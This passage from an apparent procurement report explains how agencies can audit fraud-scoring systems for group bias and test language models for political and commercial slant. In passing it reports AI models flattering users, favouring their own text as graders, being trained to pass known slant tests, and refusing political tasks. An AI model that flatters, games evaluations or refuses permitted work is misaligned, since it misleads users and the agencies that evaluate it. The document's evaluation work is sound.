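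OpenAI's half-price offer, with no minimum order, was already available by then. The department may have made the award because it preferred Claude on its merits, or because it found that moving a whole workforce in a few weeks would be too disruptive. A full competition could help show which reason applied, particularly if the department publishes how it compared the bids.

A company planning to roll out software to all its staff would usually try to fix the renewal price, or at least cap the increase, before it started. An agency that accepts a promotional price should do the same, because it will have much less bargaining power once its staff depend on the product.

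## What a bias evaluation of a scoring system needs from the vendor

An agency has to know what it needs from bidders before it can ask them to price its demands separately. To check a fraud score for bias, it mostly needs the vendor to provide the scores. It also needs to know which group each claimant belongs to and what investigators found, but the vendor usually has neither, and sometimes nobody has collected this information.

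Trade secrets therefore matter less than one might expect from the arguments over them, at least for finding a gap between groups. Explaining and closing the gap can require more access.

### Four measures of one score

Suppose the unemployment system, which flags claims that score above 80, handles 8,000 claims from group A and 2,000 from group B in a year, and 5% of the claims in each group are fraudulent. The system flags 70% of the fraudulent claims in each group, but it also flags 5% of group A's honest claims and 10% of group B's.

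| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 400 | 100 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 280 | 70 |
| Honest claims | 7,600 | 1,900 |
| Honest claims flagged | 380 | 190 |
| All claims flagged | 660 | 260 |

Evaluators commonly use four measures:

- The selection rate is the share of all claims that the system flags. It is 8.25% for group A and 13% for group B.
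- The false positive rate is the share of honest claims that the system flags: 5% for group A and 10% for group B.
- The false negative rate is the share of fraudulent claims that the system misses, which is 30% for both.
- Calibration concerns what a score means. A score is calibrated across groups if claims with the same score prove fraudulent equally often in each group. A rougher check looks only at flagged claims. Here 42% of group A's flags are right but only 27% of group B's, so a flag is weaker evidence against a claimant in group B.

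An honest claimant in group B is twice as likely to wait for payment while an investigator checks the claim, but an official who looked only at missed fraud would see no difference between the groups.

In this example a better system could, in principle, do equally well for both groups on all four measures. That stops being possible when fraud is more common in one group. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, cite proofs that no method can then deliver calibration, equal error rates and equal selection rates together. The conflict follows from the definitions:

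false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the share of a group's claims that are fraudulent, and v is the share of its flagged claims that are fraudulent. If two groups have different values of p but the same v and false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system never flags an honest claim.

Suppose 5% of group A's claims and 10% of group B's were fraudulent, and the system caught 70% of fraudulent claims and flagged 5% of honest ones in both groups. It would flag 8.25% of group A's claims and 11.5% of group B's. Of those flags, 42% would be correct for group A and 61% for group B. Somebody has to decide which of these differences matters, preferably before the vendor builds the system.

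### What documents and scores show

In the invented case, the vendor could truthfully report in its documents that its system classifies 93% of claims correctly. That figure combines both groups. It also isn't impressive, because a system that never flagged anyone would classify 95% correctly.

Documentation can lack detail even when no vendor is involved. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) built its own model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. In its public transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP withheld the model's architecture, version, training data and how representative those data were, citing a freedom of information exemption that protects law enforcement. The concern is reasonable, since fraudsters could use published details to avoid detection.

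With the scores alone, the agency can count 920 flags among its 10,000 claims and see how many claims fall in each score range. It would notice if the number of flags doubled in a week, which might mean a broken data feed or a new version of the model. But these counts would not show whether the system treated the two groups alike.

### Adding group labels

Once the agency matches each score to the claimant's group, it can see that the system flags group B 1.58 times as often as group A. Many evaluators use the four-fifths rule, from US employment guidelines of 1978, and investigate when one group's rate is less than 80% of another's. DWP treats any ratio below 0.80 or above 1.25 as notable. These limits are rules of thumb, and a ratio inside them can still reflect discrimination.

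Selection rates can't show why the groups differ. If about 12% of group B's claims were fraudulent, a system with the same error rates for both groups would also flag 13% of all group B's claims.

An audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa, shows how much an evaluator can find with this level of access. The agency's analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform, TalentClue, and send shortlists to employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) analysed about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022. The records included age, declared sex, education, salary band and how far each candidate got. The vendor did not disclose how the platform matched and ranked candidates, or any bias tests it had run. The records lacked candidates' skills and experience, and employers did not routinely report their decisions.

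Overall, the system looked fair to women, who made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. The gaps appeared when Galdón-Clavell divided the records further:

- For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men.
- For full-time jobs they shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men, while part-time jobs showed no disadvantage for women.
- Among candidates aged 46 to 55, the rates were 10.4% for women and 13.3% for men.
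- People over 55 were missing altogether, although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Galdón-Clavell could not rule out that somebody had removed them when preparing the data.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so the results of a single-year audit could have looked worrying or reassuring depending on the year. Roughly a quarter of the records did not include gender. The audit could not establish whether the gaps came from the platform, the analysts or the mix of candidates. The vendor's matching rules would have helped with that, as would the search terms the analysts used and their reasons for rejecting people, both of which Barcelona Activa could have recorded itself.

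### Adding outcomes

When investigators record what they found, the agency can compare how often each group's flags are wrong. In the invented case, it would find that 73% of group B's flags are wrong, compared with 58% of group A's.

DWP makes this comparison for its own model in the fairness assessment in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. For each group, DWP calculated how often the model referred a request to staff and how often staff then refused it as fraudulent. The model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but staff refused the referred requests at the same rate for both groups. Since the share of mistaken referrals was the same, the higher referral rate almost certainly means that honest non-UK nationals were more likely to face a check.

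A calibrated score could produce the same result if fraud were more common in applications under foreign nationals' names, so the measures conflict here. DWP points out that fraudsters misrepresent who they are. For some age groups, the model made more referrals and a smaller share of them were correct, which is harder to defend. DWP decided to retrain the model but keep using it, and judged that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination". It noted that staff make every final decision and that a referral typically delays a legitimate payment by one day.

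### Why the agency has to check unflagged claims

In the invented case, nobody has investigated the 9,080 claims that the system did not flag, 150 of which are fraudulent. Until the agency checks some of them, it can't calculate a false negative rate. It can estimate false positive rates only by assuming that every unflagged claim is honest, which would give 4.9% for group A and 9.8% for group B. These estimates are close to the true rates because fraud is rare, but the agency can't be sure that it is rare among unflagged claims without checking some.

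The agency has to choose randomly which claims to investigate for the evaluation. If investigators pick claims that look suspicious to them, they will find more fraud than usual, probably most of all in whichever group they already suspect. A model retrained on those findings would have the same bias.

DWP's approach is worth copying. It mixes a random control group in with the high-risk requests it sends to staff and does not tell them which is which, so a high score can't influence their decisions. Using this control group, DWP found that its model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud.

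The number of checks depends on the size of the gap the agency wants to detect. Suppose it draws a random sample from each group and investigates every claim in it, whatever the score. The standard formula for comparing two rates, r₁ and r₂, with average m, is:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂))]² ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

With false positive rates of 5% and 10%, n is about 435 honest claims per group. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, so if there were no gap, the test would wrongly find one about 5 times in 100. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, so the test would detect a real gap of this size about 80 times in 100.

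Since 5% of claims are fraudulent, the agency has to investigate about 458 claims from each group to find 435 honest ones. If it sampled without regard to group, it would have to investigate about 2,290 claims to get enough from group B. An agency that already investigates every flagged claim needs fewer new investigations, because it only has to add checks on unflagged claims.

American states already do something similar under a federal programme, in which each state checks a random sample of the unemployment claims it has paid. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Benefit Accuracy Measurement Fact Sheet*, the ten states with the smallest workloads sample 360 claims a year and the others 480, though some choose to check more. These samples would be a good source of outcomes for testing a fraud score. But if a fifth of the claims came from group B, a state checking 480 a year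 would need nearly five years to collect 458 claims from that group.

Missed fraud is even harder to compare, because the 458 claims from each group would include only about 23 fraudulent ones. To tell a false negative rate of 30% from one of 40%, the agency would have to investigate about 7,100 claims per group, more than group B files in three years. A contractual promise of equal false negative rates may therefore be impossible to enforce.

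### How incomplete data mislead evaluators

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits to test how much poor data weaken them. They trained one model to predict whether people on parole in Georgia would be arrested again and another to predict whether low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. They then measured racial gaps with complete data and with progressively worse data.

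Small samples sometimes made the model appear biased against the wrong group. In one case, the true gap between the groups' selection rates was 7 percentage points, but the gap was reversed in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 records and 25% of samples of 500. An auditor who reported a single figure without a margin of error could easily have accused the vendor of the wrong bias.

Missing inputs were a problem when the auditor had to run the records through the model to get its predictions. Removing one important input could hide much of a large gap, and an auditor who doesn't know all the inputs may not realise that one is missing. Synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones, performed worst. One widely used generator produced records in which the groups looked equal no matter how large the real gap was. A vendor might well offer synthetic records to protect privacy, but an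 agency should refuse them for a bias evaluation.

By contrast, tables of totals worked well. A table like the one for groups A and B is enough to calculate every error rate, and with a large sample Zaccour and colleagues could add random noise to protect individuals without changing the conclusion. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only such tables when it investigated the tax authority's fraud detection for childcare benefits, and they still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. However, an evaluator with only totals can't break the results down further by salary band or contract type, which Galdón-Clavell did in Barcelona. An agency should insist on individual records for its own use and consider publishing the totals.

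### Checking for data skew

To check for data skew, the agency needs to know what the training data looked like, but it doesn't need the data. It can compare the two populations with the population stability index (PSI), which lenders have long used to monitor credit scores:

PSI = sum of (a − e) × ln(a/e)

The agency divides an input, such as how long claimants held their last job, into bands. For each band, e is the share of cases at training, a is the share now, and ln is the natural logarithm.

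| Length of last job | Share at training (e) | Share now (a) | (a − e) × ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over five years | 50% | 30% | 0.102 |
| One to five years | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Under one year | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |

The PSI is about 0.24. Analysts conventionally treat a value below 0.1 as a small change and one above 0.25 as a large one, so this is close to the level at which many would consider retraining the model. The vendor has to supply only three percentages and the band definitions, which reveal very little about how its product works.

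A high PSI shows that the claimants have changed, but the scores may still be accurate if the model copes well with short jobs. The model can also fail while the PSI stays at zero, for instance if fraudsters start copying the job histories of honest claimants. A large change within group B may have little effect on the overall figure, because that group files only a fifth of the claims. The agency can check for such a change if the vendor supplies the training shares for each group, but a vendor that never recorded groups won't have them. A high PSI is best treated as a reason to check outcomes again soon.

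### What access to the model adds

None of these measurements requires the model's weights or source code. If the agency has what auditors call black-box access, meaning it can submit its own claims and get scores back, it can also change only the postcode on a claim to see if the score moves, or run last year's claims through a new version before that version goes live. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) want auditors to see more, including the model's inner workings and the developer's methods and internal tests.

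Black-box access is enough to count errors by group. Casper and colleagues' case for more access is stronger when the agency wants to know why the system flags so many honest claims from group B. The model might treat gaps in a wage record as a sign of fraud, and group B might include more seasonal workers. The agency could find this by altering one input at a time, but it would find it sooner with a list of the inputs and an explanation of what the developer trained the model to predict.

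Bias is harder to fix without control over the model. The agency can adjust scores only after they arrive, for example by setting a higher cut-off for group B, which could itself break discrimination law. McConvey and colleagues tested six published methods of adjusting scores this way, using 168,550 records of new students at a college in Ontario. The college buys software that predicts which students will drop out so that advisers can offer them help. The researchers could not experiment on the vendor's system, so they simulated the procurement limits by building a replica and treating it as if they had no control over it. Nobody knows how closely the replica's predictions match those of the vendor's system.

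Two of the six corrections favoured international students, who were already ahead. Before any correction, the replica predicted success for 92% of them and 76% of domestic students. As the researchers had implemented them, both corrections treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one, so they raised predictions for international students and widened the gap. One changed 706 predictions, all for international students. Among international students who went on to fail or leave, the share wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 77%, so advisers would have been less likely to contact them.

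Other corrections did harm in different ways. One brought the groups' predicted success rates close together by predicting failure for about half of all students, far more than the advisers could meet with. Another nearly removed the gap between men and women in how often the system recognised successful students, but it missed many more struggling students of both sexes. McConvey and colleagues call it "fairness theatre" when the figures on a dashboard improve but students' experience doesn't.

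The study is weaker evidence for demanding the model's weights than it may seem. The misdirected corrections came from a crude assumption about group size, and anyone with the outputs and group labels could have spotted them by comparing predicted success rates before and after correction. When the researchers set one of the two methods to favour domestic students instead, it roughly halved the gap but missed more domestic students who were struggling. Adjusting scores mostly moves errors around, so reducing them means improving the model. If the agency can't do that, the contract should require the vendor to. McConvey and colleagues suggest rights to retraining when circumstances change, and remedies when gaps exceed an agreed limit.

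### When nobody recorded the groups

Many agencies don't know which claimants belong to group B. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, does not collect taxpayers' race, so it could not directly count how often it audited Black taxpayers. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated that rate from about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits.

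The researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and the racial make-up of the immediate neighbourhood, then used these probabilities to compare audit rates in two ways. The first method counts each return partly towards each group, so a taxpayer with a 30% probability counts as 0.3 of a Black taxpayer and 0.7 of a non-Black one. The second fits a straight line to audit rates at different probabilities and calculates the difference between the line's audit rates at 0% and 100% probability.

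The invented case shows why they needed both. Suppose the agency knows only that two neighbourhoods file 5,000 claims each, and that group B files 10% of the claims in the first and 30% in the second. The system would flag 8.725% of claims in the first neighbourhood and 9.675% in the second. Counting each claim partly towards each group gives selection rates of 9.1% and 9.4%, a gap of 0.3 percentage points when the true gap is 4.75. The straight line gives the true gap, (9.675 − 8.725) ÷ (0.3 − 0.1) = 4.75.

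The line gives the right gap only because, within each group, the system flags people at the same rate in every neighbourhood. If it flagged everyone in the second neighbourhood one percentage point more often, the line would give a gap of 9.75 points and the partial counts would give 0.6, but the true gap would be about 5.1.

Elzayn and colleagues showed that the true racial disparity in tax audits also lies between the two methods' estimates if two conditions hold. The first is that the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second is that, within each racial group, it audits taxpayers with higher probabilities more often. They matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records from North Carolina, where most voters state their race, and found that both conditions held. The IRS had audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7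 times the rate of other taxpayers, even though its selection process did not use race.

The study also had data on unflagged claims, because the IRS audits a small random sample of returns each year. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of these audits to test other ways of choosing whom to audit, focusing on people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low- and middle-income workers. They found that the IRS would audit Black claimants less often than others if it chose audits to find the most unpaid tax of any kind, but more often if it looked only for overclaimed credits, which is the aim of its main programme for people claiming the credit. Much of the racial gap in audit rates came from that choice of target, so an agency should make its vendor state precisely what the score predicts.

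McCartan, Fisher and Goldin (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, proposed a correction to these estimates that reduced the error by up to 84% in a test on North Carolina voters. A simpler method is to count everyone above some probability as a member of the group, but *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) warns that this can overstate or understate a gap, depending on the cut-off. All these methods estimate averages for large groups, so an agency shouldn't use them to decide anything about one person.

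Asking people directly for demographic data is better where the law allows it, but US privacy law makes that difficult. Under the Privacy Act of 1974, federal agencies may collect only the personal information they need for their legal duties, and the Act restricts linking it with other agencies' records. The Paperwork Reduction Act usually requires public comment and OMB's approval before an agency adds a question to a form. *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the plans that 25 agencies wrote after President Biden ordered them to look for racial disparities in their programmes, and found that 21 agencies named missing demographic data as an obstacle. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so agencies have one less reason to collect the data.

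Gupta and colleagues list six ways agencies get these labels: linking records, asking optional questions, asking compulsory questions, estimating from names and addresses, surveying a sample, and having staff guess from appearance. Almost everyone rejects guessing from appearance, though food assistance offices used it until recently. DWP asks Universal Credit claimants optional questions about ethnicity and other characteristics, but fewer than 70% of those its model flagged gave usable answers, so age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could test.

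The vendor does not need any of these labels. If it returns each score with the claim number, a small agency team can match scores to groups on the agency's computers. As a similar safeguard in the tax study, Treasury economists matched the named records behind a firewall and gave the other researchers anonymous results.

### Terms for the contract

The GSA clause covers language models, so an agency buying an ordinary fraud-scoring system has to write these terms itself. If it accepts a screen that shows only flagged claims, it will have no scores for the 9,080 claims that weren't flagged.

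| Measurement | What the vendor must supply | What the agency needs |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate by group | A record for every claim, flagged or not, with its number, score, date, model version and cut-off | Group labels, or estimates of them |
| Share of flags that are right | The same records | Investigators' findings |
| False positive and false negative rates | The same records | Random checks of unflagged claims |
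| Calibration | The full numerical score, not just the flag | Findings for claims across the range of scores |
| Data skew (PSI) | Training shares for each main input, with the bands | Current shares in the same bands |
| Effect of one input, or of a new version | A way to submit test claims in bulk, before and after each update | Past claims with known outcomes |
| Cause of a gap | The list of inputs, what the model predicts and where its training outcomes came from | Staff or an auditor who can interpret them |
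| Effect of a correction | Retraining or another fix by a set date, then new scores for the same claims | The earlier results, for comparison |

The vendor should deliver the score records at least monthly, in a common file format and at no extra charge per request. Under the EU model clauses, the default is delivery at the end of the contract, which could be years too late for claimants in group B.

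The contract must also specify the measure used to judge bias, the largest acceptable gap between groups and the smallest acceptable sample. Otherwise the vendor can choose the measure that suits it. In the invented case, the vendor would report the false negative rate, which is 30% for both groups.

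## Testing language models for slant, and who sets the standard

To measure a language model's slant, an agency mostly has to compare the model's answers with one another. An agency can count a fraud score's mistakes because an investigator can usually establish whether a claim was fraudulent, but nobody can establish in the same way whether a chatbot summarised a political argument fairly.

Suppose the benefits agency's policy staff also use the letter-drafting assistant to summarise debates and compare suppliers. The agency can't inspect how the developer trained the base model, but it can send the assistant pairs of prompts that are identical except for one detail and check whether the answers differ.

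### Paired prompts, refusals and facts

To test for political slant, the agency could write two letters about the same late payment that differ only in whether the claimant mentions volunteering for a Democratic or a Republican candidate. The model's replies should be equally helpful. The agency could also ask the model for the best case for stricter job-search rules, and then for looser ones. This second test is closer to what policy staff do, but its results are harder to interpret because the evidence for the two positions may not be equally good.

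To test for commercial slant, the agency can swap names. It describes two products, attaches the developer's name to one and a rival's name to the other, and asks the assistant which product suits a task. Then it switches the names and asks again. An assistant that judges by the descriptions will choose the same description both times. If, in 100 pairs of questions, the assistant chooses the product with the developer's name both times in 27 pairs and the one with the rival's name both times in 3, the name is affecting its advice. The agency should also vary which product comes first, since models can favour the first option. GSA's March draft required vendors to document known commercial biases on request, including those from advertising and endorsements, but most of the public argument has been about political bias.

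Refusals are the easiest thing to count. If the assistant writes the case for looser rules but declines to write the case for stricter ones, graders hardly need judgement. The agency needs the overall refusal rate as well as the gap between the two sides, because an assistant that refuses every political question treats both sides equally but is useless for policy work. The March draft went further and barred systems from refusing a task because of the vendor's own discretionary policies, so a refusal could have breached the contract even if the system refused everyone alike.

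The agency can look up the answers to factual questions. It could write 50 questions whose true answers are awkward for the left and 50 whose true answers are awkward for the right. If the assistant gets 3 wrong in one set and 12 in the other, it has a problem whichever party benefits.

### How large a gap a test can detect

Say the agency sends 200 pairs of letters, and graders mark each reply as acceptable or not.

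| Result for the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both replies acceptable | 164 |
| Only the reply to the Democratic volunteer acceptable | 22 |
| Only the reply to the Republican volunteer acceptable | 8 |
| Neither reply acceptable | 6 |

The assistant wrote acceptable replies to 93% of the Democratic volunteers and 86% of the Republican ones, a gap of 7 percentage points. The gap comes entirely from the 30 pairs in which only one reply was acceptable. The 95% margin of error is:

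margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

Here b is 22, c is 8 and n is 200, which gives a margin of 5.3 points, so the true gap is probably between 1.7 and 12.3 points. With only 50 pairs and the same proportions, the margin would be 10.6 points and the agency could not rule out chance. The agency would need about 1,400 pairs to reduce the margin to 2 points.

These figures are too optimistic if many pairs resemble each other. If the 200 pairs cover only 20 topics, with ten pairs on each, the agency should multiply the margin by √(1 + 9ρ), where ρ measures how alike the results within a topic are, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.2, the margin grows to 8.8 points, which is larger than the gap. Adding pairs on new topics reduces the margin more than adding reworded pairs on the same topics.

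A paired test will also miss a fault that affects both sides equally. An assistant that flatters everyone would agree with both Democratic and Republican claimants, so the test would show no gap. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it made the model excessively flattering. The agency can look for this kind of fault by adding a neutral version of each letter and checking whether the replies to the political versions differ from the reply to the neutral one.

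### Grading by people and by models

Two people each grading all 400 replies, at five minutes a reply, would need about 67 hours in total. Another language model could grade them in minutes for a few dollars, and would apply the same instructions to every reply. But it may have its own slant, and the agency would then partly be measuring that slant. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models tend to give higher marks to their own text.

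A sensible compromise is to use graders from two developers and have people read every reply the graders disagree on, plus a random sample of the rest. Nobody grading a reply should know which model wrote it, and where possible the agency should remove the political detail before grading.

High agreement between graders can be misleading. If 90% of replies are acceptable, two graders who assigned marks at random in that proportion would still agree 82% of the time. The agency should check whether the graders agree on which replies are unacceptable.

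### Why the test has to use the deployed system

The same base model can give slanted answers in one product and balanced ones in another. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Testing the base model without that prompt would not have revealed the problem.

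According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the June draft of the GSA clause listed several ways a vendor might introduce slant, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning, retrieval and system prompts. The agency controls some of these. If its document store contains the current minister's or secretary's speeches but none of the critics' reports, the assistant's summaries will probably favour the speeches through no fault of the vendor.

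Routing and filters can have similar effects. A product may send short questions to a cheaper model, so a test using only long questions would never reach that model. A safety filter that blocks the word "strike" would mostly stop letters from union members. The right to test the system as deployed is therefore very important for detecting slant. The agency should save the model version, system prompt, filter settings and contents of the document store with each result, or it won't be able to tell who caused a gap.

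A result applies only to the configuration the agency tested, so the agency has to run the pairs again after every update and whenever its staff rewrite the prompt. If the gap falls from 7 points to 3 on a new set of 200 pairs, the agency can't yet say that the model has improved, because the margin of error on the difference between two such tests is about 7.5 points. Sending the same pairs to both versions would give a more precise comparison, and the period of access to a successor model is a good time to do this.

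### Why agencies keep the questions secret

Slant tests are easy to prepare for. A developer that knows the agency will ask about abortion, guns and immigration can train its model to give careful, balanced answers on those subjects. The model might still give slanted answers when a caseworker asks about seasonal workers' benefits. Questions from past tests also end up in training data, sometimes by accident.

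The March draft treated the government's benchmarks, test data and methods as government data and put the government "under no obligation to disclose" any of them, so an agency could keep much more than the questions secret. Agencies have a good reason to hide the questions but a much weaker one to hide the scoring rules. A vendor can reasonably accept a secret arithmetic question because everyone agrees in advance what a correct answer is, but with a secret slant test, the vendor may not know what the agency counts as slanted.

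### What published tests have found

OpenAI published its method in October 2025 in *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs*. It wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with versions worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model then graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions made answers less neutral than strongly worded conservative ones did.

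OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real replies showed signs of political bias. Most people's questions to ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics, so an agency would need the rate among political questions to estimate how often its policy staff would encounter bias.

Anthropic followed in November 2025 with *Measuring Political Bias in Claude*, which used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each pair of answers was equally helpful and thorough. These were the shares of pairs it judged even-handed:

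| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The top four models score too closely for an agency to choose between them on this basis. If all the pairs were independent, the margin of error on a score of 94% would be about 1.3 points, but it is probably larger because nine pairs share each topic. Anthropic also tested its own models, Grok and Llama with system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini without them.

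Anthropic checked its grader by having GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two agreed on 92% of cases. Human graders agreed with each other on 85%. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so an agency can repeat the test on its own system. Developers can also train on the published prompts, so a good score will mean less over time.

Both tests cover American politics and use single questions rather than long conversations, and both come from companies with products to sell. They are also out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic both tested and used as the grader, is the model being retired in Zava's example.

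For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left, and both Democrats and Republicans perceived a lean. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people saw less slant. The study measures perception, so it can't show whether an answer was inaccurate. But the agreement across parties makes the complaint hard to dismiss as wholly partisan, and the study suggests that a few lines in a system prompt can reduce perceived slant.

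In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. CAISI could define a wrong answer fairly clearly because it was looking for specific false or misleading claims. The same method would not settle whether a summary of American welfare policy is balanced.

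GSA's USAi platform is a natural place to run such tests. It opened in August 2025 and lets agency staff try models from several companies. GSA also works with CAISI on evaluation, but neither GSA nor CAISI appears to have published slant scores for the models on USAi. An agency that wants to know how its assistant performs must run the test itself or rely on the vendor's figures.

### From the executive order to the clause

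The federal standard began with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It set two "unbiased AI principles" for language models that agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion]" (quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

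The order also stops developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. A policy analyst can therefore ask for a one-sided speech, and a developer that shows users the instructions behind a slanted answer may be within the rules.

On 11 December 2025, OMB turned the order into instructions for agencies with memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum repeats both principles but leaves out the order's reference to DEI. Agencies must include terms on the principles in new contracts for language models. Where practicable, they should also amend existing contracts, at the latest before exercising an option to extend them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures and give staff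 a way to report outputs that break the principles. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

M-26-04 relies mainly on documents. If an agency decides that it needs more than the basic material every vendor has to supply, for instance because the public will use the system, it can request:

- the system prompts that govern how the model answers when the evidence is incomplete or disputed
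- the kinds of output that its filters block
- the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics
- changes that the developer made to comply with foreign regulations
- filters, prompts or fine-tuning that a reseller added to another company's model.

Vought's memorandum does not set a pass mark or require agencies to run their own slant tests. Hickok (2026), writing in *Lawfare*, criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The criticism is fair, especially since a vendor can choose test topics that suit its model. However, Vought recognises that the importance of each principle depends on the use. A tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents needs to be truthful, but its political neutrality will rarely matter. The same is true of most of the benefits agency's letters.

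GSA then had to write the principles into a contract, and changed its mind twice about how firm to make them.

| Text | The duty | Does it name DEI? | Does it ban built-in ideological judgements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Agencies buy only models that follow the principles | Yes | Yes, unless the user prompts or can readily see them |
| M-26-04, December 2025 | Agencies put the principles into contracts | No | Yes, with the same exception |
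| GSA's draft, March 2026 | Vendor makes "commercial efforts" | Yes | Yes, with no exception |
| GSA's draft, June 2026 | Vendor must "ensure" compliance | No | Yes |
| GSA's final clause, September 2026 | Vendor makes "reasonable efforts" on factual answers | No | No |

The June version was the strictest for vendors. Pullin and colleagues pointed out that the duty on bias was the only area where GSA tightened its March draft. A vendor that had to "ensure" neutrality could have breached the contract despite making every reasonable effort.

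In the final version, GSA dropped the list of principles and the ban on ideological judgements. The vendor now must use reasonable efforts to make the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The same sentence adds that it "must acknowledge uncertainty" where information is incomplete or contradictory. A lawyer could argue that the second "must" creates a separate and stricter duty.

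The documentation duty still contains the phrase "unbiased AI principles", and the testing right still contains "unsolicited ideological content". Both come from the older wording, and the clause doesn't define either.

Agencies must still follow the principles that GSA cut from its clause, because the executive order and M-26-04 still apply. On 20 October, the day after the clause became mandatory, the Defense Department's director of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent the military's buyers templates for enforcing both principles. Harper reports that Tenaglia called compliance mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the wording to its own purchases. A vendor could therefore face several versions of the neutrality rule for the same model.

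### The argument over neutral tools

The administration's case starts from the premise that a caseworker at a public agency may not add political opinions to a letter about a late payment, so the agency shouldn't buy software that does. The executive order gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures. It also says that the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work in the private market but has a duty as a buyer to avoid models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

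Much of the case for the order is persuasive, since a buyer can specify what it wants, and OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want their models to be even-handed. But DEI is the only dogma the order names as an example, which weakens the case because officials applying the order could easily look for slant in only one direction.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn, all civil society groups that work on technology and civil rights, raised the principles as a key concern in a joint letter on the June draft. After GSA published the final text, EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, supported testing for bias but worried about what officials might call "ideological", as Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’*. An agency could apply that label to content it dislikes and stop working with the vendor.

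State officials have already tried something similar. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, complaining that chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. The right ranking can't be looked up in a reference work. A vendor with a large government contract might find it easier to change such an answer than to defend it, and its private customers would probably get the changed model too.

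Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thought the final clause still left room for an official to "attempt to force the hand of a vendor", though less room than before. CDT called the text a significant improvement on the drafts.

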